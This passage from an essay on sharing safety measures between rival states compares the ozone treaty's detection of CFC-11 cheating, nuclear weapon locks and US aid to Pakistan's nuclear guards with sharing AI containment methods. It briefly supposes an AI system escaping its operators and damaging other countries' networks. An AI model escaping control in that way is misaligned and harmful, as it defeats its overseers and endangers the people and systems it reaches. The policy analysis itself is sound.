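A more fundamental difference is that a country that kept making the old coolants gained some cheap refrigerators but no power over anyone else, so the fund could work out a fair payment from the price of new factory equipment. In the side-payment calculations for an AI pause, the frontrunner has to compensate the laggard for giving up a chance to win the race, a loss that engineers cannot price.

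Verification was also easier, because banned emissions can be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years when they should have been falling. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. A country could therefore hide large-scale cheating for about five years, though not forever, and the ozone layer could tolerate that delay. A secret AI project could be finished in a fraction of that time and would leave no trace in the atmosphere.

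### Locks for other countries' weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Without the right code, nobody can arm the weapon, even after stealing it. American engineers developed the first versions around 1960, and President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962.

That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. A Soviet officer who launched a missile without permission could have started a war that destroyed American cities, so better Soviet locks would make the United States safer too. The speech gave little away, because it revealed the idea of a lock but not how to build one or get around it. The Soviet Union later installed its own blocking devices, although it isn't clear how much the speech contributed. In 1971, the two governments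 formally promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use, each by its own methods and without inspections.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a government's wish to help is often not enough for such help to succeed. A government can pass on a simple safety method by sharing the idea, as happened with the lock in 1962. Sharing a complex one requires know-how that engineers can't easily write down, and detailed discussions that could reveal how the helper's own weapons work. Both sides then need scientists who have worked together long enough to trust each other and to know which subjects to avoid.

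American and Russian laboratories built up that kind of contact in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, officials in Washington worried that someone might steal or sell its weapons. Congress paid for stronger storage containers, safer railcars and better-guarded sites. In 1994, the two governments signed an agreement that let their weapons scientists exchange unclassified information on warhead safety and security. The work continued through many political disputes, but Russia ended most of it in 2014 after relations broke down over Ukraine.

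Similar contacts with Chinese laboratories lasted only a few years, ending in the late 1990s when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The danger of a Chinese accident had not fallen, but talking to Chinese weapons scientists had become too politically damaging.

Distrust on the receiving side can also limit help, as it did in Pakistan. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that militants could seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training for Pakistan's nuclear guards. It did not share its nuclear weapon locks, because officials thought the technology would reveal too much about American weapons and the law restricted what they could give. Pakistani officials suspected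 that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their arsenal. They also kept the Americans away from the most sensitive sites, so the United States could not fully check how Pakistan used the equipment.

Shared fear was enough to make help attractive, but the kind of help depended on what the United States could safely hand over. American officials were probably more worried about Pakistan's nuclear weapons in 2001 than about the locks on Soviet ones in 1962. Yet they offered the Soviet Union only the idea of such locks and Pakistan equipment such as fences and night-vision goggles.

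### Sharing AI safety methods with a rival

The basic reason for helping applies well to AI. If a Chinese system that escaped its operators could damage American networks, Washington would benefit from better containment in Chinese laboratories, and the same is true in reverse. The argument is weaker for dangers confined to one country. American officials, for example, have little reason to help Beijing keep its chatbots from spreading political rumors in China.

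AI safety methods are harder to separate from capability than the locks on nuclear weapons. A permissive action link, which prevents a weapon from being fired without a code, does not make the bomb more powerful. Training a model on human feedback began partly as safety research but made chatbots much more useful, so a state that shares such a method may speed up its rival's AI development. Locks can also help a rival to some degree, because a commander may be more willing to spread weapons among distant bases if nobody there can fire them without a code. Containment methods and procedures for reporting accidents seem safer to share because they are less likely to increase a rival's capabilities, which is consistent with the earlier advice to begin technical cooperation with protocols.

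Publication could solve part of the trust problem that blocked the locks for Pakistan. Chinese engineers would have good reason to distrust a sealed American monitoring device, but they could read every line of an open-source program, change it and run it themselves. The country sharing the program could not know whether they used it. Washington accepted the same uncertainty in 1962 because it had given up so little by sharing the idea.

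Private ownership makes some AI safety knowledge easier to share. AI companies regularly publish safety research without needing a treaty, whereas no company could have published a warhead safety manual. But a few companies hold much of the practical knowledge about containing a powerful model and regard it as a trade secret, so a government that wanted to share it would first have to persuade or compel them. The pace of AI also makes sharing harder. Russian and American scientists had years to get to know each other while warheads changed slowly, but a method for containing this year's AI agents could be out of date before two laboratories had agreed on what they were allowed to discuss.

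States can also misjudge how much help a rival needs with safety. Schmidt Sciences, which funds some of Jeffrey Ding's later work, quotes him on the "puzzling finding" that China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power, and often leads the world on measures of safety. A good record in those fields doesn't guarantee one in AI, but it gives American officials a reason to look for evidence before they assume that a Chinese AI system would be built less carefully than an American one. In Tan's model, that assumption alone can make a frightened state race faster.

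The contacts that Ding considers necessary are now scarce, even in the nuclear field. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing ten years ago, but rivalry has since derailed the official work, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers. Experts from the two countries still met there in July 2026, without their governments.
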